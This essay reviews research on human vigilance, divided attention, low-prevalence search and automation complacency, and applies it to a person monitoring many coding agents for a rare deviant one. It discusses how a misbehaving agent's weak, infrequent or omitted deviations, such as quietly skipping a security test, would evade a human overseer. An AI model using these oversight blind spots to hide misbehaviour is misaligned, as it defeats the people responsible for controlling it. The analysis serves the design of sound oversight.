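Stopping early certainly hurts performance. Participants typically used about half of the moves available, although the only downside of each extra move was a few seconds' delay. Kon, Khemlani and Lovett (2024), in *Detecting pursuit in dynamic visual scenes*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task. They showed 94 people videos of coloured circles and asked whether the red one was pursuing any of the others, letting them answer at any time. The results, together with a computer model of the task, suggested that people who missed a real pursuit had answered too soon.

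In the ship game, people who took more moves tended to be more accurate. The correlations range from 0.12 to 0.57, but three of the four samples are small, and all of the results are statistically compatible with a true correlation of about 0.33, the value in the experiment with 126 people. Participants chose how long to watch, and conscientious people may take more moves and also look harder at each one, so a correlation can't show how much an individual would gain from watching longer.

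Early stopping can't be the main problem, because the moves people saw before stopping held enough evidence for a simple counting program to do well. On trials with the program's help, people stopped after about 16 moves on average, and the program was right 87% of the time. The simulations suggest that watching for longer would have raised its accuracy by only about seven points. Unaided people watched about 20 moves, yet their accuracy was more than thirty points below the program's.

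Forgetting is a more plausible explanation, and Patton and colleagues favour it. To detect shadowing without history trails, a participant has to remember her own recent moves and compare them with those of six other ships. Trails display these moves, so they should have helped a great deal if forgetting positions were the main problem. Under the 25% assumption, a perfect counter would find a shadowing ship more than 90% of the time from the last nine moves alone. With trails showing those moves, people still gave the right answer on only 66% of trials.

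In the second experiment, trails also helped about as much with three ships as with six, although they should have helped more when there were more ships to remember. Patton and colleagues suggest that trails mainly help people decide whether a suspect is hunting or shadowing, while extra ships mainly slow the earlier search for a suspect. With 33 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A trail shows only where a ship has been, so participants still have to remember which ships they have checked and how suspicious each one seemed. The results don't rule out forgetting of that kind.

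Poor combination of the evidence is the hardest explanation to test directly, but several results point to it. *Detection of Hostile Intent by Spatial Movements* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest, from a version of the game with no random moves. People identified the hostile ship only about 60% of the time. In this version, a shadowing ship copies every move, so one mismatch clears a ship of shadowing. Participants have no weak evidence to weigh and need only check each ship and remember which ones they have cleared. Hunting is harder to rule out because normal ships sometimes approach by chance. Still, a score this low without noise means that people had trouble before they had to do any difficult adding up.

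People may have struggled partly because of the evidence they chose to collect. In the same experiment, people did better when they moved in several directions over a trial, with some runs of moves in one direction. Someone who always moves left learns little, because a ship that happens to be heading left looks just like one that is shadowing them. Changing direction lets them tell the two apart. The equivalent for coding agents would be to watch them across different jobs, since an agent may have a legitimate reason to touch another folder in one job.

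People also seem to give too much weight to short coincidences. In the pursuit videos, Kon and colleagues traced false alarms to circles that briefly moved parallel to the red one. A perfect observer would use later movements to correct for such a coincidence, but someone who settles on a suspect and stops looking misses that evidence.

People must lose evidence even about the ships they are watching, because divided attention alone does not explain the results. If someone shares 15 moves among six ships, each gets two and a half, and a perfect counter with two or three moves per ship would do about as well as participants did in the first experiment. But divided attention alone would produce far more improvement with fewer ships than participants showed. With three ships, each would get five moves, enough for a perfect counter to find the right one more than 90% of the time. In the 2024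 experiment, participants found the right ship no more than 61% of the time, whatever the number of ships.

Finding a suspect seems to be harder for people than judging one. When the program highlighted the most likely ship from the sixth move onwards, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, and people needed fewer moves. Half of the participants also saw a running tally in words, such as that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of their last 15 moves, but this made no significant difference to accuracy. When people had the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time.

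Even then, people's figures imply that they rejected roughly one correct highlight in ten, so they would have found the ship more often by always accepting the highlighted one. They also accepted about 71% of the wrong highlights. When the program disappeared for the last two trials, accuracy fell below its starting level, so seeing the right ship highlighted hadn't taught people to find it.

These results suggest that early stopping causes some of the loss but isn't the main cause. Forgotten positions account for at least the nine points that trails recovered. Most of the rest probably comes from which ships people look at, which moves they use to test them, and how they keep track of suspects. The experiments can't show whether people keep a tally badly or forget it. A study could test this by making everyone watch all 35 moves and then showing some of them the current count for every ship,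 not just for the leading suspect.

Forgetting probably matters more in an overseer's job than in the game. A typical trial lasted half a minute, at about two seconds per move. The deviant coding agent makes one stray edit an hour, so the evidence against it builds up over days, interrupted by meals, meetings and other agents' work. Each piece of evidence is also much weaker. Under the 25% assumption, one ship move carries about as much information as fifteen of the hourly suspicion scores used earlier for the coding agents. Participants in the ship game were untrained volunteers, and experienced overseers might search better. But even an experienced overseer couldn't keep twenty separate counts in her head for a week, so she would need a written record of who did what.

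## How does detection fall as the number of agents grows?

How many agents one person can oversee depends on how her attention changes as agents are added. When a twenty-first agent joins the twenty she already watches, she might be able to watch it without attending less to the others. She might instead watch all of them at once and give each less attention, or check them in turn and reach each one less often. The loss in detection differs greatly among these cases.

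### Three models of divided attention

In the most optimistic model, *parallel watching without a capacity limit*, the overseer watches every agent at once, each as well as if it were the only one. Her sensitivity (d′) to any one agent therefore doesn't depend on the number of agents. Detection still falls a little, because a larger group requires a stricter criterion.

In the *shared-capacity* model, she also watches all the agents at once, but she can take in only a fixed amount of information per minute and has to divide it among them. With N agents, each gets 1/N of the evidence it would get alone. Since d′ grows with the square root of the number of observations, it shrinks in the same way:

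d′ with N agents = d′ with one agent / √N

In this model, an overseer divides a fixed number of observations equally among her agents, as the perfect observer did with her 1,000. Her sensitivity to each agent is half as high with four agents as with one, and a quarter as high with sixteen.

The remaining model is *looking in turn*. The overseer gives one agent her full attention and learns nothing about the others until she reaches them. Suppose she spends 30 seconds on each of twenty agents, so a full round takes ten minutes. A two-minute deviation fills a fifth of the round, so she has about a one-in-five chance of catching it. The chance is 25% if seeing any part of the deviation is enough, and 15% if she needs to see a full 30 seconds of it. Skill doesn't help her catch the deviations she misses, because she is looking at other agents when they happen. With four agents, a round takes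 two minutes, so she will always see some of a two-minute deviation.

The table below shows hit rates, calculated from the models rather than measured, for a deviation that lasts two minutes. An overseer who watches only the deviating agent for the full two minutes has a d′ of 4 for a "weak" deviation and 8 for a "strong" one. A single 30-second look supplies a quarter of the evidence and therefore half the d′. In every case, the overseer keeps the chance of any wrong report near 5% each time she judges the whole group.

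| Agents (N) | Weak, parallel | Weak, shared | Weak, in turn | Strong, parallel | Strong, shared | Strong, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 96% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 92% | 9% | 11% | 100% | 48% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 3% | 4% | 100% | 15% | 18% |
| 40 | 84% | 1% | 2% | 100% | 4% | 8% |

If an overseer could watch every agent in parallel without dividing her attention, adding agents would hardly reduce detection. If she instead shares her capacity among all the agents at once, or looks at them in turn, the models predict that detection will collapse. Both models divide one person's attention, and their predictions are so close that hit rates alone will rarely distinguish them. An overseer who shares her capacity learns a little about every agent, while one who looks in turn learns a lot about a few. If she cut her looks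 to one second each, she could check each of twenty agents six times in two minutes, and the two models would barely differ.

### One bent path among several

The cleanest tests of these models use objects moving on a screen, where the experimenter can control exactly how much one object differs from the rest. Tripathy and Barrett (2004), in *Severe loss of positional information when detecting deviations in multiple trajectories*, showed people objects moving in straight lines and measured how sharply a path had to bend before they noticed the bend. When only one path bent, this threshold rose steeply with the number of paths. For one observer it was 3.3° with a single path, 12.3° with two and 32.9° with four.

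That loss is much larger than shared capacity predicts. If d′ grows in proportion to the angle of the bend, halving d′ should double the threshold, so four paths should have needed a bend of roughly 7°, but this observer needed about five times that. Tripathy and Barrett concluded that people can monitor only about one path at a time for bends close to the threshold. The figures come from a single observer, so the exact steepness of the rise may not be typical, but the threshold clearly rises with the number of paths.

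When every path bent by the same amount, the threshold stayed flat for up to ten paths, so a busier screen doesn't by itself make a bend harder to see. The result is also evidence against people watching all the paths in parallel with no capacity limit. They would get ten separate readings of the same bend and could average them, which should cut the threshold to about a third of its value for one path. Splitting a fixed capacity across the paths would keep the threshold flat, since ten readings with a tenth of the evidence each add up to one good reading. Watching one path and ignoring the others would also keep it flat, because every path bends. The argument against parallel watching assumes that people would average the readings if they could, and they may not.

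The flat result also helps explain why supervising a swarm of robots could feel easy and still go badly. An overseer can judge a swarm of a hundred by watching a few robots if a fault slows all of them, but to notice a fault that slows only one, she has to be watching that robot. A study that measures how well overseers judge the health of the whole swarm could therefore find that its size has little effect, and that finding would not apply to detecting a single deviant agent.

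Tripathy and Barrett also gave the path that would bend its own colour, so that people knew where to look. The number of other paths then made little difference. Giving each path a different colour, so that people could tell them apart, didn't help. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from not knowing which path to watch.

People do much better when the deviation is large. In *On the effective number of tracked trajectories in normal human vision* (Tripathy, Narasimhan and Barrett, 2007), the paths bent by 19° to 76° and observers said whether the bend was clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers used the share of correct answers to calculate how many paths each person had *effectively* tracked. For example, if one of ten paths bends and an observer is tracking four, she sees the bend 40% of the time and guesses otherwise, so she gets 70% correct. Someone tracking one path would get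 55%.

The effective number of paths people followed was four or five for bends of 76°, but only one or two for bends of 19°. The total number of paths on the screen had little effect on this number. Whether the team mixed large and small bends together or showed them in separate blocks didn't matter either, so people were probably not deciding in advance how many paths to follow. If someone could follow four or five agents out of twenty, and the deviation left no record, she would be following the deviant agent about 20% to 25% of the time. Both the figure of twenty and the step from moving objects to agents are extrapolations.

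Ma and Huang's re-analysis of the trajectory experiments offers a better explanation than a limit on how many objects people can track. Such a limit would, oddly, have to be four or five objects when the bends are sharp and only one or two when they are gentle. In the re-analysis, people divide a resource among all the paths, so they track every path but less precisely as the number grows. A rough idea of a path is enough to reveal a 76° bend but not a 19° one. On this account, converting the scores into a number of tracked objects mistakes lower precision for fewer objects tracked.

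Early experiments on multiple object tracking suggested that people could follow about four moving targets, and many psychologists took four to be a fixed property of the visual system. With some changes of method, people could follow eight or nine, and they managed fewer when the objects moved faster or were closer together. Alvarez and Franconeri, in *How many objects can you track*, argue that tracking draws on a limited resource that people can divide flexibly. *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources* reports that people could track two targets only at a much lower speed than one, even when the objects were widely separated, which rules out interference between neighbouring targets as the explanation.

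Vul et al. (2009), in *Explaining Human Multiple Object Tracking as Resource-Constrained Approximate Inference*, compared people with an ideal observer. The ideal observer also made many of the errors people make, because the scene itself is uncertain. But it reproduced the trade-off between how fast objects move and how many of them people can track only when it had a limited resource to allocate, which could be either attention or memory.

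Crowding can make it harder to follow one member of a large group, even for someone who already knows which one to watch. *Moving in groups* (Scott-Samuel, Holmes and colleagues, 2015) tested why predators find it hard to pick off one animal from a herd, with 24 students as the predators. A border marked one small square among 20, 40 or 80 identical ones for a second, and the student then had to follow it for four more seconds. The experiment also varied the size of the display, to separate the effect of the number of squares from that of their density. Density explained the results better than number did. It made tracking harder when the squares changed direction unpredictably, but had no detectable effect at the most predictable setting. The students had a single known target, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding a deviant agent. The results suggest that an overseer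 who already has a suspect can keep track of it in a large group, as long as other agents don't crowd it.

### How much longer it takes to notice

Joseph Lappin, Douglas Morse and Adriane Seiffert measured detection speed instead of accuracy. In their experiment, described in the Psychonomic Society's *The hazard (functions) of detecting the pounce on the prey*, black dots moved randomly near a red "prey" dot. At unpredictable moments, one black dot turned and headed straight for the prey, and the observer pressed a key as soon as she saw it. No signal marked the start of a trial, which makes the task more like an overseer's than most laboratory experiments, although pursuits were frequent, at about eighteen a minute.

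Five well-practised observers took part, including the three researchers. With two, four, six or eight dots on screen, the average response time rose by about 60 milliseconds for each added dot, from about 0.74 seconds with two dots to 1.1 with eight. The miss rate was 0.1% with two dots and 1.7% with eight, and false alarms made up about 3% of all key presses. Hit rates alone would have shown almost no effect of the number of dots, because each pursuit continued until the observer noticed it or the dot had nearly reached its prey.

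Lappin and colleagues found a simpler pattern than the averages show when they calculated the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of detecting the pursuit in the next instant given that the observer hasn't detected it yet. At every stage, the hazard rate was proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of dots. It climbed for roughly the first 0.9 seconds, while the movement became easier to distinguish from random wandering, and then levelled off. After that, the chance that a pursuit was still undetected halved about every 0.07 seconds with two dots and every 0.29 seconds with eight. The hazard rate was also proportional to 1/N in a second experiment with one, four and twelve dots.

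If r is the rate at which an overseer would detect a deviation when watching one agent, and the deviation lasts for a time t, the rule gives:

hit rate = 1 − e^(−rt/N)

When the deviation lasts long enough that rt is much larger than N, the overseer nearly always finds it. When the deviation is brief, the hit rate is close to rt/N, so doubling the number of agents or halving the deviation's duration halves the hit rate.

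A fixed capacity divided among the dots would produce a rate proportional to 1/N, and Lappin and colleagues interpret their result this way. But looking at the dots in turn can produce the same rule. Someone who picks one of twenty agents at random every 30 seconds has about an 18% chance of landing on the deviant one within two minutes, almost the same as the overseer who checks them in order. To match the observers' speed with the dots, a person looking in turn would have to move to a new dot about every 50 milliseconds. She couldn't do that by moving her eyes, which settle on only three or four places a second, but she might conceivably do it by shifting her attention while her eyes stay still.

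The rate of detection depends on how conspicuous the deviation is, and that rate is then divided by N. Tripling the speed of the dots roughly doubled the rate at every set size, which implies that each additional dot added about 107 milliseconds to the detection time at the slowest speed and 54 at the fastest. When the prey was hidden, so that observers had to recognise a pursuit without seeing its destination, responses were slower, misses and false alarms were more common, and the 1/N rule no longer fitted well. The Psychonomic Society's *Spreading your attention divides your rate of conscious perception* describes a later study by Lappin and colleagues that varied the task in other ways and found the same effect of set size in every condition.

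At sixty milliseconds per agent, an overseer would need only about six seconds for a hundred agents, if that rate held for so many. But a coding agent takes far longer to examine than a dot. If she needs five minutes to read an agent's recent log, and picks agents at random with repeats allowed, she will take 100 minutes on average to reach the one deviant agent among twenty. Unlike a dot's movement, a stray edit stays in the record after the agent has gone back to work, so she may find it late but need not miss it, as long as she can read as fast as the agents write.

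### Drones, camera walls and swimming pools

Experiments with dots isolate attention well, but professional overseers have better displays, more experience and other work to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) studied experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. Five of them monitored the technical health of several drones at once, and the researchers changed the display between rounds.

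One study began with five drones and a form that showed one drone's data at a time. Operators had to compare thirteen readings with a paper checklist, which took about five minutes per drone, so checking all five would take about 25 minutes. Operators found most faults late. On average, they took three minutes to notice a drone leaving its route. They found the work exhausting within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone.

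Porat and colleagues then put all the forms on the screen together and marked each reading as normal, doubtful or faulty. Operators now detected a fault in about five seconds on average, and this did not change when the number of drones doubled from five to ten. A full check of one drone still took two minutes, but the marks let operators notice a fault without waiting for their next check of that drone. If operators watch all the drones in parallel, detection time should stay the same as drones are added, and people seem able to watch this way when the sign of trouble is obvious at a glance.

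Although the same display helped operators notice one kind of deviation quickly, it did not help them notice drones that left their routes. That still took them about three minutes, until Porat and colleagues added an alert for it too, which cut the time to five seconds.

The number of drones each person could handle changed just as much. With summary symbols for each drone, operators felt they were losing control when the seventeenth drone arrived. With added graphs for tracing the source of a fault, operators managed only about ten, because they spent more time investigating each problem. Porat and colleagues published no hit rates or false-alarm rates for this study, so the limits rest partly on how operators felt. The same five people used the displays in order, at least a month apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

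Watching video was harder. In another of Porat and colleagues' studies, ten operators each had three drone cameras and had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of them gave up before the end of the four-minute scenarios. In a later study, operators with software to help them missed 3% of the vehicles that entered or left a building, whether they had two cameras or three. Three cameras were manageable in the later study but not the earlier one because the tasks and some of the tools were different.

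With four cameras, operators felt lost, and some stopped looking at the fourth, which is a different failure from spreading attention too thinly. If an operator ignores one of four pictures and events are spread evenly across them, the hit rate can't exceed 75%, however well the operator watches the other three. An average over all four pictures wouldn't show that one went unwatched.

Security cameras pose the same problem on a larger scale. Tickner and Poulton tested people with up to 16 television pictures in 1973, and research on such displays has repeatedly found that people detect less when they watch more pictures at once. Experienced CCTV operators seem to know this, and when given the choice, they watch a scene on a single separate monitor instead of on the wall of screens. They look at scenes in turn, using what they know about where trouble usually starts. That probably works better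 than checking the cameras in a fixed order, but they can miss trouble where they don't expect it.

Lifeguards may have the most familiar version of the overseer's task, since they must spot one swimmer in difficulty among many. *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims* (Laxton and Crundall, 2018) tested 21 lifeguards and 21 other people on 45 video clips of three, six or nine swimmers in an indoor pool. The study varied both the number of swimmers and how the victim drowned, which is the right design for separating the effect of the number of swimmers from that of the victim's conspicuousness.

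In later work from the same group, *Visual search for drowning swimmers* (Laxton, Crundall and colleagues, 2020), lifeguards responded to drownings faster than other people did, but their eye movements were no different. Laxton, Guest and colleagues found the same with footage of real incidents in crowded pools. If an overseer's success depended only on how often she looked at each swimmer in turn, the lifeguards should have scanned better. Experience seems instead to have raised the d′ of a single look without changing the length of the round.

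A lifeguard also has to decide how long each look should be. The simulated pool in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour* holds 32 bathers, and a drowning bather sinks slowly over 30 seconds. A lifeguard who gives each bather one second needs 32 seconds to check them all. She has about a 94% chance of looking at the victim during the drowning, but that look will often come in the first few seconds, when there is almost nothing to see. Some lifeguard agencies recommend scanning the water every ten seconds. Smith, Obine and colleagues (2025) set out to compare this strategy with more natural scanning in *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards*. In the simulated pool, a ten-second scan would guarantee three looks at every victim, each lasting about a third of a second. Whether three short looks are better than a one-second look depends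 on how much the lifeguard can see in a short one. A third of a second may be enough to notice a swimmer lying face down, but an overseer can learn nothing from a coding agent's log in that time.

Evidence from people supervising groups of robots is more limited. Bahodi and colleagues compared groups of three and six robots, but prevalence per robot also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size.

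### Does one curve fit?

The effect of adding objects varied across studies. The smallest bend people could detect in a path was ten times larger with four paths than with one. Each additional dot slowed detection of a chasing dot by 60 milliseconds, but drone operators spotted marked faults just as fast with ten drones as with five. Accuracy dropped steeply between three and six objects in Gao and colleagues' chasing scenes, while accuracy in the ship game fell little between three and nine ships.

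The shared-capacity model is probably the best starting point. It explains the results with chasing dots, the flat threshold when all the paths bend, and the trade-off between the number of objects and their speed. It underestimates detection when a deviation stands out on the display, as the marked faults did. It seems to overestimate detection of the slightest deviations, perhaps because the person must compare each object's current position with its remembered one and can do this for only one object at a time.

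Even if the shared-capacity rule were exactly right, studies would find different slopes depending on the strength of the deviation and the set sizes they compared. In the table of predictions, the rule gives a drop in the hit rate of 59 percentage points from one agent to four when the deviation is weak, and 4 points when it is strong. From four agents to ten, the drop is 31 points in the weak case and 48 in the strong one. A strong deviation provides more evidence than the overseer needs, so the first few extra agents barely lower the hit rate. Once that surplus is gone, the hit rate falls quickly, then flattens near the bottom. An experiment that compares only two set sizes could land on any part of this curve, so an employer who saw no loss between two agents and four shouldn't assume that eight will be fine.

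No single maximum number of agents follows from the research, because the limit depends on the hit rate the employer wants and on how strong and how long the deviation is. Suppose an employer wants an 80% hit rate for a two-minute deviation, with a 5% chance of any false alarm. Under shared capacity, one person could watch two agents if the deviation is weak and six if it is strong. If the employer accepts a 50% hit rate, the limits rise to three and nine. A weak deviation that lasts eight minutes gives the overseer as much evidence as a strong one that lasts two, so it would also allow six agents at the 80% hit rate, provided she can keep adding up what she has seen.

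Porat and colleagues suggested a maximum of about 15 drones for an operator who monitors their health, and three for one who also directs their cameras. These figures are useful for those tasks and displays, but the team's research shifted from how many drones one operator can control to how to divide the work among several people. A company that wants a figure for its coding agents would have to measure one by planting deviations of the kind it fears and counting hits and false alarms with different numbers of agents. It would have to measure again whenever it changed the display or the agents learned to misbehave more subtly.

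## What happens when misbehaviour is rare and the watch is long?

In the ship game, every trial contained a hostile ship, and pursuits among the chasing dots began about eighteen times a minute. The person watching twenty coding agents may go a week without seeing anything wrong. When an agent does misbehave, she could miss it because her attention has faded after hours of watching. Even at the start of the day, she could miss it because weeks of clean logs have led her to expect another one, or because she has stopped checking closely after finding the agents' work fine every time. A rest break might restore her attention, but it wouldn't change what she expects to find or how much she trusts the agents.

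### How detection falls during a watch

Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of long watches during the Second World War, when he saw radar operators detect fewer signals the longer they monitored their screens. In his clock test, a pointer moved in regular steps and people had to report its occasional double steps. Detection was reliably worse after the first half-hour, as Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025). A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

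A falling hit rate could reflect lower sensitivity (d′) or a stricter criterion. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter and d′ did not fall, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell.

Parasuraman later found conditions that seemed to explain the disagreement. He had people listen to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to compare each sound with one they remembered. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would if people became more reluctant to report. Sensitivity declined only when people had to compare sounds from memory at the faster rate.

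In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity losses were much more widespread. Klein and Feltmate give the average effect size as 0.71. This is the drop from the first period of the watch to the last, divided by a measure of random variation in the scores, so it doesn't mean that d′, the measure of sensitivity, fell by 0.71. Reading an agent's log means comparing symbols with a remembered idea of normal work, but only eight of the 138 conditions involved both symbols and comparison from memory.

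Some psychologists doubt that these losses are real, because people on watch make too few false alarms for d′ to be measured accurately. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4 while she grows more reluctant to report, so that her hit rate falls from 90% to 68% and her false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 0.02%. With only 100 normal events in each half of the watch, she will probably make no false alarms in either. If so, the experimenter enters 0.5 false alarms for each half, because the formula for d′ can't use a rate of zero. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.9 to 3.0, although her ability hasn't changed.

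Thomson and colleagues tested this explanation by having people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which encouraged more false alarms. When the team compared only responses to the targets and these similar words, the criterion became stricter during the watch but sensitivity did not fall. In a reply, Fraulini and colleagues objected to the theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues' argument ignores large parts of the literature.

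Lapses of attention can also look like a loss of sensitivity. If an observer with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate stops paying attention for a quarter of the last hour, her rates for that hour fall to 60% and 3.75%. Her calculated d′ then falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and her c rises from 0.40 to 0.76, even though she is as sensitive as before whenever she is paying attention. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. Another study that used the method found lapses together with a stricter criterion and a real loss of sensitivity.

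The stricter criterion is therefore the best-established part of the decline. Some loss of sensitivity is probably real too, and Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to reject it completely. But many experiments can't settle whether sensitivity falls, because researchers rely too heavily on hit rates, accuracy and reaction times, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out.

The decline also depends on how long the signal lasts. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people's detections do not fall over time when signals stay in view. The vigilance decrement therefore affects people who watch agents live more than people who review their logs, where stray edits remain visible.

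### Too much work or too little?

Psychologists have explained the decline in nearly opposite ways. According to the overload theories described in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, continuous watching is stressful and demanding, and people run short of the mental resources it needs. According to underload theories, the work is so monotonous that people stop attending to it.

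Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested an underload theory, which holds that detection declines over a watch because people withdraw effort and carry on mindlessly. They used questionnaires to measure perceived workload and stress on two types of vigilance task, and concluded that the decline reflects limits on effortful attention instead. People who had stopped trying should not find a watch demanding. High ratings don't rule out boredom, though, because keeping a wandering mind on a dull task can take a lot of effort.

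The effect of event rate also supports the overload explanation. In See and colleagues' analysis, the predicted loss of sensitivity rose from near zero at the slowest rates to an effect size of about 1.0 at the fastest when people had to compare sights or sounds from memory. Boredom alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

The evidence for underload comes largely from research on mind wandering. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian review studies in which people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time, and more often when tasks were easy, long or monotonous. In one flight-simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not interact with the system. They tended to think about unrelated matters rather than use the free time to plan ahead. Gouraud and colleagues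 argue that theories that treat vigilance as hard work don't explain this.

Giving an overseer fewer agents should slow the decline in detection if she is overloaded, but might make it worse if she is bored. Breaks should help in either case, so their success can't show which explanation is right. Klein and Feltmate expect several explanations to hold at once, to different degrees in different jobs. An overseer reading twenty busy logs is probably closer to overload, and one waiting for an alert on a quiet screen is probably closer to underload.

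Part of the decline may be a response to how rare signals are, rather than to fatigue or boredom. People often start a watch expecting more signals than there are, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies found strong support for this explanation.

### How rarity changes what people report

Doctors worried about rare targets first, because most patients don't have the diseases radiologists look for. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied the problem in the psychology laboratory with simulated baggage searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed about four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

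Later experiments on this *low-prevalence effect* used many kinds of pictures. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe miss rates rising from 10% to between 30% and 40% or more when prevalence falls and nothing else changes. Unlike the clock test, these searches keep the picture in view until the person decides to move on. The effect should therefore affect an overseer who reviews logs, even if she is rested and takes as long as she likes.

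Most of the change comes from a stricter criterion. With d′ fixed at 2.5, an observer who misses 10% of targets has a false-alarm rate of about 11%. If she is strict enough to miss 35%, her false-alarm rate falls to under 2%. Being stricter is sensible if she wants to make as few errors as possible. At 1% prevalence, the criterion with the fewest total errors would miss 72% of targets. But minimising total errors means treating a missed intruder in the company's software as no worse than a needless check, which few employers would accept.

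*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* explains the stricter criterion in terms of evidence accumulation. When targets are rare, people begin each judgment closer to deciding that an object is harmless, so they need more evidence to decide otherwise. This would help the deviant coding agent, because each of its edits gives only slight grounds for suspicion.

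People searching for rare targets also declare a picture clear sooner and look directly at fewer of the objects in it, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Habit may play a part, since someone who repeatedly answers "absent" can start to do so too quickly. Stopping early should reduce sensitivity a little, because people collect less evidence. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found somewhat lower sensitivity at low prevalence, but the change was tiny compared with the shift in criterion.

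Professionals show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and US airport security officers, and in drivers looking for road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* quotes miss rates at work of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures also reflect how hard the targets were to see, so they don't measure the effect of rarity alone.

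Rarity causes similar trouble in computer security. When people handled 300 emails in a simulation, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed if they made up 1% of the messages than 5% or 20%. A company that installs a good filter therefore reduces the number of attacks but makes its staff more likely to miss those that get through. The same could happen with coding agents if software blocks nearly all their stray edits before the overseer sees them.

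Feedback on their decisions makes a large difference to how people respond when targets are rare. In Caruso and colleagues' review, drivers looking for hazards and people identifying abnormal blood cells became stricter about what they counted at low prevalence only when they received feedback. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes widen a category instead as it becomes rarer, including items they would previously have left out. An overseer who never hears whether her reports were right might start to report harmless edits.

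In practice, an overseer probably gets lopsided feedback. If she stops a normal agent, its users will complain, but she may never learn about a deviation she missed. I expect this to make her more reluctant to stop agents than the balanced feedback in most experiments would, although the experiments don't test this directly.

### Automation that almost never fails

An overseer who trusts her agents may also stop checking them. Psychologists call this *complacency*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarizes definitions in which a person monitors an automated system less often than she should, and performance suffers as a result.

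Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of this complacency. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the software's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with changing reliability.

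Gouraud and colleagues report that people who monitored the system by hand detected over 70% of malfunctions. When watching the automated system was their only task, people caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. The loss in detection therefore seems to come largely from where people direct their attention. A programmer who monitors twenty agents while writing her own code would be more likely to miss misbehaviour than a full-time overseer.

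People who see software fail repeatedly can learn that it needs watching. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, so participants couldn't learn this from earlier failures. Among people who did a simple monitoring task, and among those who did a complex one alongside other work, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who did only the complex monitoring task caught it equally well in both periods.

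A failure near the end of a session comes after both a longer watch and a longer period without failures, so the single-failure result could reflect fading attention, growing trust or both. People with only the complex task watched for just as long and performed well, which is hard to explain by the length of the watch alone.

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), the closest experiment to an overseer's quiet week, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors. It failed to flag one target, which 34% of participants caught, and it flagged one thing that wasn't a target, which 67% caught. With 73 people, chance variation alone leaves a range of roughly 24% to 46% for the missed target and 56% to 77% for the false alarm.

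The false alarm was probably easier to catch because a flag shows people where to look, while an omission leaves nothing on the screen to prompt a check. A coding agent that quietly skips a security test would be more like the omission. But the target the software missed may simply have been hard to see. Every participant also saw the same near-perfect automation, so the experiment can't show how many more people would have caught the errors if errors had been common.

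Participants' trust in the automation rose if they missed its errors and fell if they caught them. An overseer who misses a deviation could become more likely to miss the next one, because the agents' record still looks perfect to her. People who caught the false alarm also moved their eyes around the feeds in a more complex pattern in the two minutes centred on it. That might be why they caught it, or they might have started looking around because they noticed something wrong.

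An overseer who misses a failure isn't necessarily complacent. If twenty agents go wrong once a year between them, an overseer with other useful work may be right to check them only occasionally, and she will sometimes miss a failure through bad luck. Her employer would have to specify how often she should have checked before calling her complacent.

### What happens to rarity when agents are added

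Deviations are more frequent in a bigger group, which an employer might hope would keep the overseer alert. If each agent deviates once in 100 hours on average, an overseer would face a deviation every five hours when watching 20 agents and every hour when watching 100.

But if the overseer reviews the work in separate pieces, such as one agent's log for one hour, about 1% of those logs contain a deviation, however many agents there are. The low-prevalence experiments vary this percentage, so they give little reason to expect that adding agents would make her less strict.

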